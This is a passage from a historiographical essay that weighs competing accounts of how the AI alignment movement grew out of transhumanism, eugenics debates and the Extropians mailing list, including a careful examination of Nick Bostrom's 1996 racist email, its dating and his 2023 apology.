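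That claim is about the wish to build AGI, but other writers have broadened it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) presents it as an account of the roots of the AI safety movement. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some critics consider all concerns about alignment fundamentally rooted in eugenics. The broader versions need more evidence, because the reasons people wanted AGI may differ from the reasons people worried about its goals.

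The lineage has at least three steps: from eugenics to the biologist Julian Huxley, from Huxley to the Extropians, and from the Extropians to alignment. Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia says he developed transhumanism while he was president, which its own dates contradict, but he certainly belonged to both movements. The step from Huxley to the Extropians is weaker, since people can take a word from someone without sharing his politics. The step from the Extropians to alignment is strong, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the list itself about whether a superintelligence would be moral.

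The whole chain is real only if every step was real transmission. If each of the three steps had a 70% chance of being real, independently of the others, the chance that all three were real would be 0.7³, or about 34%.

The critics' best evidence comes from published work. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres points out that Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than others. Bostrom added that evolution is too slow for this to matter before other developments overtake it. But he and Anders Sandberg returned to the subject in 2017, so it was not a passing remark. The 2002 paper also discusses superintelligence, so Bostrom held both concerns at once, but this doesn't show that either led to the other.

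Transhumanists had rejected the association with eugenics years earlier. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which Bostrom mostly wrote, condemned the old programmes for their coercion and their "racialist and classist assumptions". Torres answers that transhumanists' other writings contradict this, and gives many examples, mostly about IQ.

Ozy Brennan's Asterisk article *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies to the critics mainly on whether the ideas are dangerous. Brennan sees nothing sinister in atheists looking for meaning in a better world, as humanists have done since at least 1933, and writes that Torres's case for the danger centres on the movements' fondness for wild thought experiments. Neither point is much evidence of where the ideas came from.

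Another common objection is that the acronym lumps together people who disagree. Globaia's summary acknowledges that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to them. This is a fair answer, but if people can build AGI without knowing the ideology, it must have reached them through money, institutions or vocabulary, and the historian needs separate evidence for each route.

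In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both AI's boosters and its "doomers" to the same bundle of ideologies. A common origin may explain why both groups take superintelligence seriously, but it can't explain why only the doomers came to fear it.

### Safety as a rebranding

Gleiberman calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" in a history that does not rely on eugenics. She argues that transhumanists with a reputation for reckless optimism recast their programme as humanitarian. In her account, they first promised to save lives with new technologies and later to prevent those technologies from causing catastrophes, while still wanting them built.

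She makes a good case that the ideas are continuous. In 2002, nine years before the Centre for Effective Altruism began, the Singularity Institute was asking whether "a small donation would do more good" anywhere else. Effective altruists also built explicitly on a 2003 paper in which Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. So there is evidence that these earlier ideas influenced longtermism as well as resembling it. In *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, Kessler (2024) accepts this part of the critics' case, though he notes that each movement in the bundle has its own genealogy.

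Gleiberman's evidence that safety was a tactic is weaker. She relies on an essay by James Hughes that urged transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe. Yudkowsky knew of the essay, since he quoted its abstract on the Extropians list on 6 January 2002. Hughes may have encouraged him and Bostrom to talk about safety in public, but he did not give them the idea. Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and Bostrom had been arguing for safeguards since 1998.

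The archive has better evidence of eagerness to win converts. Bostrom plainly wanted them in August 1996, when he told fellow transhumanists that there was a justification for "trying to spread our views" and called theirs "an idea whose time has come". A historian would need private letters or strategy papers to show that he or anyone else planned to win converts by disguising transhumanism as charity. Hughes's essay was public, so it isn't that kind of evidence.

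### A longer political tradition

Most accounts of transhumanism begin after 1945, but Bell and Taillandier begin with two British socialist scientists of the 1920s, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. Haldane predicted that embryos would grow outside the womb, and Bernal imagined people replacing most of their bodies with machinery and settling space. Bell and Taillandier then pair Huxley with the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, and Max More with Bostrom. They argue that over the century transhumanism moved from socialism to liberalism and from Britain to the United States, and that its early focus on biology widened to include computing and AI.

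Haldane's views give some support to Gebru and Torres's argument, because he advocated eugenics and wanted to prevent the "inefficient one per cent" from being born. But he also accused mainstream eugenicists of using obsolete biology to make racial and economic inequality seem natural, so a historian could accurately quote either position.

Three pairs of thinkers, decades apart, mainly show that similar ideas recurred, though the evidence for some of the links is stronger. For example, Max More was praising Esfandiary as a pioneer by 1995. For Haldane and Bernal, one could search the Extropians archive to see who mentioned them, when, and whether those people had read their books or only heard of them.

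Bell and Taillandier use the archive to help explain two prominent men, More and Bostrom, which suits a study of political thought. Their study does not show that the list's 2,000 or so authors shared More's libertarianism or Bostrom's interest in global regulation.

### From speculation to discipline

Burden and colleagues divide the history into three eras. Before 2000, thinking about the dangers of AI was mostly speculation. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others began to reason more rigorously, treating machines as agents that try to maximise some measure of success. After about 2014, the success of deep learning and the attention Bostrom's book attracted brought in money, researchers and experiments.

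Some of the transmission of ideas in this account is easy to verify because academic papers cite their predecessors. Bostrom's work on instrumental convergence builds openly on Stephen Omohundro's. But relying on papers leaves gaps. Burden and colleagues place the formation of online communities in the second era, although the Extropians list opened in 1991 or 1992. Bostrom's RatioBot of March 1999, which has a table of values and searches ten moves ahead, is a simple agent of the kind they associate with the 2000s. It appeared in an email, so a history built from papers leaves it out.

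The lists could also help date a change in the Singularity Institute's work. Burden and colleagues write that the institute later stopped trying to build advanced AI and concentrated on making it safe, but that "it is not clear exactly when this occurred". Messages the institute's staff posted on SL4 should narrow the date considerably.

### One month, read four ways

The *Extropians* subject index for August 2000 has more than 300 subject lines. Judging by the titles alone, each kind of historian would probably choose different ones.

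| History | Would probably quote | Would probably pass over |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathisers | "How to build a Mind", "Paths to nanotech", "Vote on Values, Bet on Beliefs" | "FWD (PVT/Skeptic) Dr. Johnson's website on bigfoot", "NLP (Neuro Linguistic Programming) as an Extropianistic Tool!" |
| Critics | "genius babies", "genius genes", "Somalia prospering" | "Limits of tolerance", "Keeping track of US Legislature votes." |
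| Historians of political thought | "My Extropian Manifesto...", "Randian paradigm challenged", "Freedom Ship" | "Telomeres", "more efficient photovoltaics" |
| Researchers in the field | "COMP: AI and mathematics: Proofs" | Almost everything else |

"Tofu Safe?" and "the Root Beer Challenge" would be of little use in any of the four histories. Yet threads about supplements, genetically modified crops and Stephen King's online novel take up a good part of the month, and someone who read only one of the histories would not know this.

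The same thread can also support opposite histories. "Vote on Values, Bet on Beliefs" was Robin Hanson's slogan for letting prediction markets guide government policy. A sympathiser could quote it to show foresight, while Gleiberman counts prediction markets among the goals that transhumanists carried unchanged into effective altruism. A critic who cites "genius babies" as evidence of eugenics should also read the thread about Australia barring single women from fertility treatment. Its subject line begins "What the Hell?", which suggests that the sender objected to the state deciding who could have children.

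One month is a small sample. Eugene Leitl, a subscriber to the Extropians list, was astonished by how little of the discussion was about technology. More told him that the list's topics varied considerably over time, from physics or genetics to philosophy and culture (More, 1996, *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*). A historian could guard against choosing convenient threads by picking several months at random, sorting every thread in them by topic, and reporting the totals beside the quotations.

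### Bostrom's email of August 1996

The best-known message in the archive is now a reply by Bostrom that does not mention AI. On 22 August 1996 a subscriber named David Musick argued that it is sometimes good to present ideas bluntly, "with no sugar coating" (Musick (1996), in *Offending People's Minds*). Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student in London, replied that he had always liked repugnant formulations if they were logically correct. He gave as an example the statement that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He denied disliking Black people, and used a racial slur to illustrate what he thought others would hear. He concluded that such bluntness would appeal to many people on the list but might be a poor way to communicate with outsiders.

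Subscribers objected quickly. Sarah Marr replied that nobody can be uncompromisingly objective while choosing words because they are repugnant. Fred Moulton called the sentence at best a confusing example of a "truth", and suggested that people who want to illustrate offensive truths pick examples about themselves. Eric Forste warned Bostrom that insisting on easily misunderstood language would get him into trouble, but had no problem with discussing the statistics in neutral terms.

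The page dates Bostrom's message 24 August, but Marr's and Moulton's replies are both dated 23 August. The most likely explanation is that Bostrom's computer clock was a day fast, in which case Marr replied after about five hours. The date matters because Bostrom wrote in 2023 that he had apologised within 24 hours. If his clock was still fast, the apology should be dated 24 or 25 August. Two later messages from him in the thread are not apologies. On 26 August he defended provocative words as "the most expressive part of my language", and on 30 August he was still explaining what the sentence had meant. He could have apologised for the slur before these messages and gone on defending the claim.

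Torres found the email in 2022 while working on a series of articles about longtermism and eugenics. The archived page has no sender line, and the signature reads "Niklas Bostrom", so Torres wrote to everyone in the thread to check that it was genuine. One participant confirmed it. Torres also asked Sandberg, who thought it was probably authentic and then apparently warned Bostrom. The best proof that Bostrom wrote the email is that he admitted it on 9 January 2023, when he published it himself with an apology. He said he wanted to get ahead of a smear campaign.

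The apology caused a second controversy. Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. Torres and other critics thought he had failed to withdraw the claim itself. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* brought the story to a wider audience. Oxford University investigated and told him in August of that year that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom added this finding to his statement as an excerpt with a gap in the middle, so historians should ask the university for the full text.

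Sandberg defended his colleague partly by arguing that the email had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". People who had been students in the 1990s replied that it was just as offensive then. The thread mostly supports them. Subscribers objected at once, even though the list prized free speech, but several of their objections were to the wording.

The email is good evidence of what Bostrom believed about race and IQ in 1996 and of how he expected the list to react, but poor evidence about the origin of alignment. Nothing in it connects those beliefs to a fear of intelligent machines, although people who rank one another by intelligence may, as a critic might argue, be more likely to fear a machine that outranks them all. Bostrom's December 1998 argument that great intelligence does not guarantee good motives does not depend on any belief about human groups.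 The email is also not evidence of how Hal Finney, Dan Clemmensen or Yudkowsky reached their positions.

It is also unclear how typical the email was. There seems to be no published count of how often subscribers made racist remarks or how others usually responded, and one thread cannot establish either. According to Globaia, Gebru and Torres cite 1996 messages, taken from Torres's earlier work, in which "leading figures" ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom became a leading figure later, which is also why people looked for his old posts. Gebru and Torres also cite members who feared that the media would brand transhumanists as racists or neo-Nazis. That fear could reflect a guilty conscience or real distaste for such views.

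The email was originally a minor part of Torres's article, included as background to what Bostrom published afterwards, and Torres's case does not depend on it. Giving the publications more weight is right because readers can check them for an argument, while the email shows only an attitude.

### Quoting people who did not expect it

Bostrom sent his message about a month after the public archive opened, and More had told the list on 3 August where to find the archive, so the message was not private. Even so, subscribers in 1996 could hardly have expected strangers to search their words by name decades later, which is a reason to quote them with care. It is a weaker reason than the promise of privacy that covered the list's first five years.

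If a collection from those years turns up, Hanson's (1996) proposal in *Old Extropians Archives* is a sensible starting point. Hanson suggested that subscribers send their old mail to one volunteer, along with permission to publish their own messages. A program would then delete the messages of anyone who had not agreed, including passages that other people had quoted. This would keep the promise but leave many arguments with only one side, and people who have died can no longer give permission. A library could keep the complete collection closed and release the filtered version in the meantime.

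Pseudonyms cause practical problems as well as ethical ones. Globaia names the founders of the Extropy Institute as Max More and Tom Morrow, while Gleiberman cites a 1988 text by Bell and O'Connor, who are the same two men. Both have been open about this, so linking the names harms nobody and prevents a historian from counting four founders. Where someone has kept a pseudonym separate from a legal name, the historian can nearly always make the same argument using the pseudonym alone. Paraphrasing obscure subscribers is also safer than quoting them, because anyone can find the author by searching for an exact quotation.

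A history that quotes someone's early writing should give their age at the time. Yudkowsky was a teenager when he defended his early views on superintelligence, and he later publicly rejected them. Bostrom was an adult when he wrote his 1996 email, but it is evidence of what he thought at 23, and attributing the same view to him at 50 requires something he wrote later.

A historian can explain the email without printing the slur, but the archive should keep the exact original text so that later readers can check what its author was apologising for.
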